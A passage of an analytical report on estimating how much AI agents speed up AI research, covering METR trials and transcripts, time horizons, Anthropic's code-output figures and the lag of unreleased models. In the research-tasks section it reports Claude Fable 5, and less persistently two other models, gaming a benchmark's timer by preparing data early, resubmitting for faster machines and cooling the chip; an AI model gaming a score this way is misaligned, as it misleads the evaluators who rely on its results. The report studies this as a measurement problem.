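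The formula assumes that the researcher notices every failure and then does the task by hand. If failures were random, trying again would be faster. Each attempt takes two hours, including specifying and checking, so a success would take 2 ÷ 0.75 = 2.7 hours on average. But agents often fail at the same tasks every time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

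Using the agent saves time only if specifying the task, waiting and checking the result together take less than the expert's time multiplied by the agent's probability of success. Short tasks and tasks whose results are hard to check often fail this test. METR (2026) notes that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. To estimate a research speedup from an agent's abilities, METR would need to know how long people spend prompting it, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. It suggests measuring this with screen recordings or logs of people's work with AI.

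### METR's analysis of transcripts

Amy Deng tried to compare these times using Claude Code transcripts from seven METR technical staff in January 2026. To estimate the time each person spent with AI, METR counted the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message, counting each period once even if they were using several agents. To estimate the time without AI, METR had GPT-5 estimate from a condensed version of each transcript how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed. Tamkin and McCrory used the same definition of time without AI for Claude conversations.

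GPT-5 was instructed to count only successful work, so failed requests, abandoned plans and time spent setting up agents added nothing to the time without AI. The staff's messages still counted towards the time with AI. The method therefore corrects for failures and for at least some of the time spent on instructions and checking. It could still miss long stretches of reading without typing, but it counted a single quick message as a full ten minutes.

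The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold for one person to 13-fold for another. METR considers each figure a soft upper bound on that person's true uplift. GPT-5 probably overestimated the time without AI. Its estimates typically differed from 34 staff estimates by a factor of two to three, and were longer in most cases. Staff also do work they specialise in, so they would have finished it faster than a typical experienced engineer. When METR asked several of them how much Claude Code had sped up their day's tasks, all gave lower figures than the transcript-based estimates.

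Cadillac tasks, which people would not have done without AI, also inflate the figures. One staff member estimated times for eight pieces of finished work and said the equivalent of 3.5 of them would not have existed without AI. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken without AI.

The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with Claude Code, at four times the usual speed, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, that eight-hour day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so the multiplier is 2.5. This is uplift on new tasks, because it is based on how the researcher spends a day with AI. If coding had taken up half of an eight-hour day before AI, that day's work would take 1 + 4 = 5 hours with AI, so uplift on old tasks would be only 1.6.

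METR calls the bound soft because someone could gain even more from AI outside coding, though it thinks this unlikely for these seven people.

The person with the largest time saving used the most agents at once, averaging at least 2.3 main agents, compared with 1.05 to 1.5 for the others. Across all seven people, those who ran more agents at once tended to save more time. METR could not tell whether running agents in parallel caused the savings, and the additional tasks may have been less valuable. In the worked example, parallel agents could remove the researcher's half hour of waiting, but not the time needed to specify tasks, check the results and redo tasks that failed. The multiplier on the example's tasks would rise from 2.2 to 2.5, so very large savings require tasks that need little checking and rarely fail.

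### Time horizons

An AI agent's time horizon is easy to mistake for a speedup, because both involve human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it as a measure of how difficult a task an agent can complete. They collected 170 software and research tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours, ran each agent on each task about eight times, and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

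probability of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^β]

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β describes how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which its probability of success is one half.

An agent with a 16-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 16 hours. The horizon is measured in the person's time, and METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The researcher's speedup is a separate quantity and can be much smaller than 16 times. Suppose the researcher spends one hour specifying such a task, the agent works on it for two hours, and the researcher spends two hours checking the result. Half the time, the agent fails and the researcher has to do the task by hand, which adds an average of eight hours. The average total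 is 1 + 2 + 2 + 8 = 13 hours instead of 16, a speedup of 1.23 times.

The agent would help more with shorter tasks, because it would fail less often. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for an 80% success rate was four to six times shorter than the one for 50%, which would put this agent's 80% horizon at roughly three to four hours. But doubling the horizon does not double the work a company can automate. METR expects that an agent which needs half as many interventions will fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer.

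Time horizon estimates for individual models are also imprecise. METR estimated about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. In March 2026 it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and it later warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

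The same proportional increase in human completion time does not always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks that took people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for AI. Increasing an AI system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

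The trend is more reliable than any single estimate, because a batch of unusually easy or hard tasks shifts the horizons of all models in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. This shows that AI is quickly becoming more capable, but to calculate a speedup, an analyst would still need the success rates, the time spent checking the work, and the share of research that such tasks make up.

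### Tests on research tasks

Some tests compare AI agents with human experts on AI research. An early example, RE-Bench (Wijk et al., 2024), contains seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as making a training script run faster, writing efficient code for a graphics chip, and using small experiments to predict the best settings for a much larger training run. The human experts had eight hours per task to get the highest score they could.

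Because these tasks have no natural finishing point, an analyst has to choose a score at which to compare times. Kwa and colleagues used the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. If an agent reached that score in one hour, its completion-time ratio would be 8. The ratio would not show whether the agent could go on to beat the best human results. The human experts could also use AI tools, which may have raised their scores, so the ratio could be lower than it would be against experts working without AI.

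Newer models can complete longer research tasks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model succeeded at two of three AI research tasks that would take a human expert more than 40 hours. This is evidence that the model can do some research of this length, but three tasks are too few for a good estimate of how often it would succeed.

Agents can also improve on the best published human work when the goal is easy to measure. Evaluators asked Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to speed up the training of a small image classifier on a single graphics chip. The classifier had to reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. The fastest known program took 1.98 seconds. Each model made five attempts and could process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt.

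Fable's best program took 1.83 seconds, an improvement of 7.6%. It began training on shrunken images, which take less computation, and later switched to full-size ones. Researchers had long done this with larger image datasets, but not in the published record attempts on CIFAR-10. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record. When they started from an older, slower program, they made it faster mainly by shortening the training run and adjusting settings. In one attempt, Opus 4.8 listed the technique Fable used, but wrongly stated that a known program already included it, and never tried it.

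The scoring system had credited Fable with a 22% improvement. Much of that came from changes that reduced the recorded time without making training faster. Fable prepared data before the clock started, resubmitted programs for another chance at a faster machine, and left the chip idle for a minute to cool it before the timed run. The other two models also gamed the score, but less persistently. The evaluators had to examine Fable's changes and run its best program 200 times to establish the real gain.

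This kind of checking can take up much of the human time in the formula. A company that skipped it would have thought the gain was almost three times as large as it was. Checking is also harder when the goal is vaguer than a training time.

METR has begun to test models on longer and more open-ended research tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports how public models did on a set of AI research tasks that includes some of this kind. One was to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If an agent never succeeds at a type of task, its speed is irrelevant, and a researcher who tries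 to use it loses the time spent instructing it and checking its work.

### Who the human experts are

The choice of human experts can change a completion-time ratio as much as the choice of AI. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of relevant experience. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they have not worked on the project before, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors.

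People who know a project can be far faster than people who don't. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors several real problems from METR's own code and compared their times with those of the people who maintained it. A missing-file error took a maintainer 5 minutes to fix and a contractor 81. Another problem took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes. Overall, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The AI agents' success rates roughly matched what Kwa and colleagues would have predicted from the contractors' times, but were worse than they would have predicted from the maintainers' times. The agents failed all 30 attempts at one job, adding simple comments to ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes.

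In the worked example, suppose the ten hours is a contractor's time and the researcher, who knows the project, would need only two. The average time with AI is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.5 hours. The multiplier is 0.8, so the agent slows the researcher down even though it is 20 times as fast as the contractor. The developers in METR's 2025 trial, who also knew their projects well, were slowed down by a similar amount.

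Familiarity also speeds up checking, which makes AI more useful. METR's maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to assess an attempted solution, compared with 8 minutes for contractors. If the researcher in the example needed only half an hour to check the agent's work, the average time would fall to two hours, the same as without AI.

The gap of 5 to 18 times comes from only a handful of problems in one project. The gap is probably smaller for most tasks in METR's time-horizon tests, which METR designed to require little background knowledge. Even on these tasks, people spend time on things that an expert who does such work daily would not. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that contractors spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took 25%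 to 75% of the time.

Pay can also distort the times. METR offered contractors bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. This encouraged them to work quickly, but also to guess or to abandon a difficult task for one that paid better. On the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR discarded the failed attempts when calculating how long a task takes, because many people had failed for reasons that would not affect an AI agent, such as boredom or a lack of relevant expertise. But discarding them makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who would have needed longest are the most likely to give up.

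*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises AI time horizons by 28% to 47%. Ignoring those attempts therefore understates AI's capability, while using people unfamiliar with the project overstates it. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours for the contractors themselves, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because of how they paid the contractors. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that even these imperfect human success rates are a better standard for AI than a fixed 50%, because people also fail more often as tasks get longer. By that standard, AI would match human experts' time horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty.

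### Tasks too long to time

Timing human experts becomes impractical as AI agents take on longer tasks. METR paid developers $150 an hour in its 2025 trial. At that rate, timing three people on one month-long task (about 167 hours each) would cost about $75,000, and some of them would probably not finish. An evaluator would need many such tasks, and AI might improve considerably before the experts were done.

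Researchers estimate the human times for many of the longest tasks. In the original time-horizon study, Kwa and colleagues had measured times for 148 tasks and estimates for 21. Cotra notes that the long tasks, which matter most for the newest models, are more likely to have estimated times.

Errors in these estimates could make progress appear to accelerate. Suppose the true time horizon doubles from 10 to 20 hours in four months, but researchers have estimated the 20-hour tasks at 40 hours and the shorter tasks correctly. The measured horizon would double twice in those four months, so progress would seem twice as fast. METR mentions the same concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025. If researchers had overestimated the time for all tasks by the same factor, every horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would be correct.

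ErnestScribbler tested several such errors and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned its best people to the hardest tasks. If it had, those tasks would appear shorter than they should, and AI horizons would appear to grow more slowly.

Evaluators can avoid human times altogether by comparing AI models with one another, as METR did in its fixed-task pilot. They can also rank long tasks by how many models complete them, but would still need some human times to convert the ranking into hours.

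For very long projects, even the meaning of a human completion time becomes unclear. Month-long projects usually involve colleagues and regular feedback, but METR's time-horizon tasks up to early 2026 were self-contained and involved no conversation with another person. METR points out that an AI with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year project with ordinary guidance from a manager, or might be able to do it alone. The human time would be three years in both cases, but the speedup would be smaller if the AI needed a manager's time.

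## Inferring the speedup from the amount of code produced

Companies already record how much code their staff produce, so an analyst can look for a speedup without running an experiment or asking staff how long their work would have taken without AI. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged (added to the shared codebase) 8 times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. The amount per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026.

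Anthropic says the eightfold figure "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. In July 2026, Kwa tried to estimate the real gain. He presented the result as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it.

### From code output to researcher uplift

Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, which is roughly the median guess of the people he asked. He also assumes that AI does nothing to speed up the other half, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. Under a Cobb-Douglas production function, which keeps these shares fixed,

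researcher uplift = M^s = 8^0.5 = 2.83

where M is the growth in code output and s is the share of time spent coding before AI. Researchers produce eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else, and the combination is worth √(8 × 1) times as much as before.

The result depends heavily on s. The uplift would be 1.9 if coding took up 30% of researchers' time and 4.3 if it took up 70%. It exceeds 2 only if coding took up more than a third. Kwa uses 50% throughout for simplicity, and says a more thorough analysis should vary s.

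### Why the elasticity barely matters

Nobody knows how easily code can replace other research work, so Kwa repeats the calculation with a CES function for elasticities of substitution, σ, other than 1. Code output can grow because people code faster or because they spend more time coding:

M = g × (share of time spent coding with AI ÷ s)

where g is the speedup of coding per hour. People who divide their time in the most productive way will spend this share of it on coding:

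share with AI = s × g^(σ − 1) ÷ [(1 − s) + s × g^(σ − 1)]

If U is the researcher uplift, the expression in square brackets equals U^(σ − 1), according to the CES formula for uplift in value. Substituting it gives

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ − 1) = g^σ × U^(1 − σ)

With M = 8 and s = 0.5, each elasticity implies one coding speedup and one researcher uplift:

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup | Time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
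|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The inferred coding speedup varies widely with how well code substitutes for other work, but the uplift hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will move their time away from coding, so coding must have become very fast for code output to grow eightfold. If it is a good substitute, they will spend most of the day coding, and a much smaller speedup is enough. The uplift is about the same in both cases because the larger speedup applies to work that loses its value sooner as researchers do more of it.

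This near-perfect balance is a coincidence. For elasticities close to 1, Kwa shows that

change in ln U ≈ s × (1 − s) × [½ (ln M)² − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The expression in square brackets is zero when ln M = 2, or M = 7.4. At M = 8 it is only 0.08, so raising the elasticity by 1 raises the uplift by about 2%. The elasticity matters more the further code output is from 7.4 times its old level.

Kwa also uses the eightfold growth to narrow down the elasticity. If it were zero, every piece of research would need code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, researchers would then free up only the half of the day they used to spend on it, so they could at most double their output of both, and an eightfold increase would be impossible. Kwa thinks coding is less than 23 times as fast and still takes up more than 17% of researchers' time, which implies an elasticity above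 0.5. Anthropic could test this by measuring how much time its researchers now spend coding.

He concludes that code output is a better starting point than the speed of coding. If an analyst knows only that coding has become eight times as fast, the uplift could be from 2.2 to 4.5 for elasticities between 0.5 and 2. If the analyst instead knows that code output has grown eightfold, the range is 2.75 to 2.91, because output also reflects how people have chosen to spend their time.

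### Wordier and less useful code

The calculation treats a line of code from 2026 as equal to one from 2024, although AI code is often wordier. Kwa estimates how much wordier from METR's early-2025 trial, using the ten developers who finished tasks both with and without AI. They added about 1.83 times as much code per task with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, which gives an uplift of √4.4 ≈ 2.1. The ends of the interval give uplifts of 2.6 and 1.8.

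The AI models in that trial were more than a year older than those Anthropic used in 2026, so they may be a poor guide to how wordy the newer models are. Kwa argues that wordiness cannot explain most of the increase in code, given when it happened. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code by the end of 2025, and Kwa's impression is that later models are not much wordier. Even if only the growth since then were real, code output would have risen 3.2-fold, for an uplift of 1.8. But code could also get wordier as coding gets faster, because researchers have less time to read it and notice the bloat.

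Anthropic could measure wordiness directly. It could take samples of code written by people and by Claude, have an AI shorten each sample as much as possible without changing what the code does, and compare how much it removed from each.

Code quality matters as well as quantity. According to Anthropic, many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. If they are right, poor quality explains little of the eightfold figure, though good code can still serve an unimportant purpose.

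AI probably speeds people up most on low-stakes code, such as single-use scripts. Kwa models this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts that cannot easily replace each other. If each took up half of coding time before AI, the eightfold growth would correspond to speedups of 22.6 on low-stakes code and 2.8 on high-stakes code, and the researcher uplift would be 2.49. Raising the low-stakes share from 30% to 90% lowers the uplift from 2.66 to 2.33. Correcting for wordiness as well gives uplifts between 1.84 and 2.08.

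Some of the new code comes from Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them quick. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes were worth much less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's ordinary work. Anthropic (2025) found that 8.6% of its staff's Claude Code tasks fixed minor problems that people usually put off. That share is small, but the figure is from 2025, and the share of lines of code may be very different.

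The CES function already accounts for some of this, since in it each additional line is worth less than the one before. A further correction is necessary only if the value of extra code falls faster than it does in the function. Code can also be valuable without being research. Anthropic's engineers build products such as Claude Code, and a surge in product code would raise the company's output per engineer without speeding up work on the next model.

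### Time and contributors

All of these models assume that people divide their time in the way that produces the most research. If they code too much, perhaps because it has become more fun, the formula overstates the uplift, because it assumes the extra code was worth the time. Suppose AI makes coding five times as fast, and researchers increase their coding time from 50% to 80% of the day. Code output rises by a factor of 5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 8, and the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of 2.83. But their other work has fallen to 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 of its former amount, so the true uplift is √(8 × 0.4) = 1.79. If they had kept coding for half the day, the uplift would have been √5 = 2.24.

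The number of contributors can also distort the average. Anthropic counts anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months. If salespeople start writing a little code with Claude, they lower the average and hide some of the growth. If occasional contributors stop, the average rises even though nobody is working faster. Kwa thinks a large effect of this second kind is unlikely.

He also notes that the figure of 8 is an average and may not describe the median contributor. The formula takes a root of code output, so applying it to the average overstates the uplift when gains are uneven. Suppose ten engineers used to write equal amounts of code. One now runs many agents and writes 53 times as much, while the other nine write three times as much. Average output has grown eightfold, so the formula gives an uplift of 2.83. Applying the formula to each engineer separately gives 7.3 for the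 first and 1.7 for each of the others, an average of 2.3.

### Rush's objection to a single metric

Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible for a researcher at Anthropic. But he thinks Kwa changed his mind too much over one number, and expects that no single metric will fully explain the early stages of self-acceleration. He gives the problems above more weight than Kwa does, and is less sure that changes in who counts as a contributor are unimportant. He estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much real code, which would make the uplift 1.6 under the Cobb-Douglas formula.

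Rush's corrections are no more extreme than Kwa's, but their combined effect is large. With half of research time spent on coding, the uplift falls below 2 once the corrections together reduce code output by more than a factor of two. In Kwa's central estimate, wordiness alone accounts for nearly a factor of two.

Kwa's figure may also be too low, because AI probably helps with work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22, and Rush's estimate from 1.6 to 1.8. Overall, Kwa thinks coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. The code figures are compatible with that, but they don't rule out an uplift of 1.6.

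Epoch AI has tried a measure of output that depends less on the number of lines. It had language models estimate how long each merged pull request from 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On 8% of the days they worked in the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged code estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. No engineer could write that much by hand in a day, though someone may merge several days' work at once. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

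### The 45-fold increase

In October 2026, Anthropic published a much higher figure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file in the United States before selling shares to the public. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

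If this figure and the earlier one measure the same thing, code per engineer rose 5.6-fold from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, after rising 2.3-fold in the first quarter and 1.4-fold in the second. Timing explains part of the jump. Anthropic published the eightfold figure in June, before the second quarter was over, and Kwa estimates that output had passed 10 times the old level by the end of the quarter. The average for the next three months would still be more than four times the level at the end of June.

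A change in what Anthropic counts could explain the rest. The June figure covers lines merged into the codebase. Montoro points out that the filing does not say whether a contribution is a line, an edit or a set of changes, or how much of the code goes into use without human editing. Anthropic has counted in more than one way before. In June it reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the lines merged for production, but its leaders had put the share at 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code. Many such scripts are meant to be used once, and AI has probably increased the amount of this kind of code the most.

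The filing's other figure, that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September, provides a rough check. If both figures count lines, the code not written by Claude could be as much as 4.5 times what an engineer produced in 2024. Engineers who now mostly direct and review Claude's work are unlikely to type that much. Either Claude's share is well above 90%, or the total includes a lot of automatically generated code.

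The two figures therefore should not be joined into one trend unless Anthropic recalculates the second quarter by the new method. But it is possible to work out what a true 45-fold increase would imply. With half of research time spent on coding, the formulas give these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup | Time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 550 | 4% | 3.7 |
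| 0.7 | 116 | 19% | 4.9 |
| 1 | 45 | 50% | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 27 | 84% | 9.6 |
| 2 | 23 | 96% | 12.2 |

The elasticity now matters a lot, because 45 is far from 7.4. The uplift more than triples between the top and bottom rows, whereas at eightfold output it changed by only 6%. Kwa's lower limit on coding time (17% of the day) would rule out only the lowest elasticities. His upper limit on the coding speedup (23 times) would rule out every row, but he chose it when output had grown eightfold, and coding may have become faster since.

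Corrections for wordiness and low value also become more uncertain at this scale. Kwa's factor of 1.83 lowers the Cobb-Douglas estimate from 6.7 to 5.0, and Rush's combined correction lowers it to 3.8. Both corrections apply to a time when engineers could still read much of what AI wrote. Anthropic reported in June that human code review was already a bottleneck, and engineers who produced several times more code by September must have read a smaller share of it. If the whole jump from 8 to 45 came from counting more kinds of code, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would still be 2.8.

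### The share of work that AI leads

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of speedup. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* adds that this share depends on which code is counted.

Anthropic has also estimated AI's share of its research and development, including work other than coding. Campbell (2026) reported the result in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI, which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates AI's automation of each from 0 to 5. At the second-highest level, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise.

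IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 broader and narrower categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

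Converting this estimate into a speedup requires knowing how long people spend on each kind of work. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads took up 26% of staff time before AI and now take none. If AI did not speed up anything else, uplift on old tasks would be 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35. If AI also made the remaining work twice as fast, uplift would be 2.7.

The growth from under 1% to 26% also comes partly from dividing automation into levels. Suppose a quarter of the work used to take 30% of the human time it took before AI, and now takes 20%. If that change moves these tasks into the level counted as led by Claude, the share of work led by Claude could jump by 25 percentage points, although staff would save only another 2.5% of their original working time.

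The estimate is still useful alongside the code figures because wordy code cannot inflate it. It also bears on Kwa's assumption that AI speeds up only coding. If Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, it must take part in much of the research besides coding, and even a small speedup there would raise his estimate. But collaboration doesn't always save time, as METR found in its 2025 trial, and the ratings come from the same model family whose contribution they measure. Anthropic could check the ratings by having staff rate a sample of the tasks and record how long they spend on each.

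## Public tools compared with laboratories' unreleased models

Outsiders can test only the AI tools that companies let them use, while researchers at those companies also work with unreleased models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that more than two dozen sources told her Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. A trial with public tools could therefore measure a small speedup correctly and still miss a much larger one inside a leading company.

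### Why the speedup may be larger inside a company

The company can run its models far more than outside users can. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's offhand guess that AI companies use about 10,000 times as much computing power to run their AI as outside users do. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for self-acceleration.) Even if he is right, the speedup would grow by much less than a factor of 10,000. If an agent succeeds in half of its attempts at a task, four attempts raise the probability of at least one success to 94%, provided that failures are independent, which they often are not. The company also needs an easy way to recognise the successful attempt.

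A company can also build tools around its own code. The AI in METR's 2025 trial lacked information that experienced contributors had never written down. A company can give its agents access to internal documents, records of past experiments and the machines that run new ones. At Anthropic, Claude needed such access to find out why training jobs were crashing.

Staff at AI companies have probably had more practice with coding agents too. The technical workers METR surveyed in early 2026 had used these agents for an average of seven months, and many people at the companies that make them started earlier.

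AI research differs from the software maintenance in METR's 2025 trial. Many research tasks have a measurable goal, such as making a training run faster, and this makes them well suited to AI agents.

Several small differences can add up to a large one. If newer models, bigger budgets, better tools, more practice and more suitable tasks each raised the speedup multiplier by 10%, together they would raise it by 61%, for example from 1.3 to 2.1. The real effects probably overlap, since people need practice to benefit from better tools. A company could isolate the effect of the model by randomly assigning its researchers the newest internal model or the best public one for the same task.

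### How long models stay internal

Anthropic's staff got access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on April 7, but did not make it generally available. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page about a successor, explains that people could misuse models this capable for cyberattacks or dangerous weapons. Anthropic developed its Fable models to offer similar capabilities more widely. The public therefore waited more than six weeks for a model with similar capabilities.

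The next known case came that summer. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reported on August 18 that Anthropic had disclosed an internal "Model 2" in its August risk report. It was stronger than Mythos 5, which Gizchina describes as the company's best public model at the time. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the report assessed Anthropic's models as of July 15, so Model 2 was probably at least a month old when Gizchina covered it. In November, an Anthropic mathematician used another unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

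These dates give only minimum lags, because they do not show when the public got an equally good model. Outsiders may never get one. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed keeping future models for internal use only, because many employees doubt that the companies can release them safely.

Unreleased models also change the apparent trend in AI progress. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration at Anthropic from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to 1.9 times. These figures measure model scores rather than researcher uplift, but they show that public data can make progress look slower than it is.

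### How a lag becomes an error

If uplift grows by a steady percentage, the error from a release lag is easy to calculate:

true uplift ÷ measured uplift = G^(L ÷ 12)

where G is the factor by which uplift grows in a year and L is the lag in months. Suppose uplift inside a company rises from 1.3 to 2 in a year, so G is 1.54. With a three-month lag, a trial at the end of the year would measure 1.80 when the true value is 2. The true uplift is 11% higher than the measured one. The error increases with both the lag and the rate of growth:

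| Growth in uplift over a year | Six-week lag | Three-month lag | Six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54-fold (from 1.3 to 2) | 5% | 11% | 24% |
| 2-fold | 8% | 19% | 41% |
| 4-fold | 17% | 41% | 100% |

Each percentage is how much the true uplift exceeds the measured uplift. The calculation assumes that the release lag is the only difference between the trial and the company.

The trial also takes time. If it runs for four months and the analysis takes two more, the average result is four months old at publication. Adding a three-month release lag makes it seven months out of date. If uplift doubles every year, the true uplift at publication is 50% higher than the published figure.

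If uplift grows steadily and the lag between unreleased and public models stays constant, public trials show the same growth rate a few months later. If the lag lengthens, they understate growth. For example, if uplift from unreleased models doubles in a year while the lag grows from three months to six, public models advance by only nine months' worth of progress, and measured uplift grows 1.68-fold.

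Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the lag between internal use and public release to lengthen. Before a release, a company has to build safeguards and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud providers, and train the model for uses that don't help its own research, such as making slides. As using models to speed up AI research becomes more valuable, companies will have less reason to spend time on this work. Patel also points out that even if the lag stays constant, faster progress widens the gap in capability between internal and public models.

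### Why the gap could be smaller or reversed

Researchers at leading AI companies may work on problems where AI helps less. In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed developers down more on tasks they knew well, and these researchers are often among the world's experts in their fields. New research ideas also have fewer precedents in a model's training data than ordinary software.

Researchers at AI laboratories may have to wait for computing power. AI agents and experiments can compete for the same chips, and a researcher who writes an experiment in one hour instead of five gains little if the experiment then waits two days to run. A developer fixing a small open-source program can usually test a change immediately.

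Safety measures could reduce the benefit of internal models, though automatic blocking probably has little effect. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and found that its real-time monitoring had blocked about 0.002% of them. Security work can cause longer delays. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had postponed the initial training of a recent model to make time for it.

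Enthusiasm among staff can make the gap between public tools and laboratories' unreleased models look larger than it is. The median multiplier in Anthropic's surveys of November 2025 and February 2026 was 2, which is 1.6 to 1.9 times the results of METR's follow-up trial (1.22 and 1.04). If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in METR's first trial did, the remaining gap is only a factor of 1.1 to 1.3. That gap could exist because developers withheld tasks from the follow-up trial.

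Comparing a survey at a company with a trial outside it is therefore a poor way to estimate the gap. An analyst would need to use the same method in both places, which requires the company's cooperation.

### What companies and evaluators disclose

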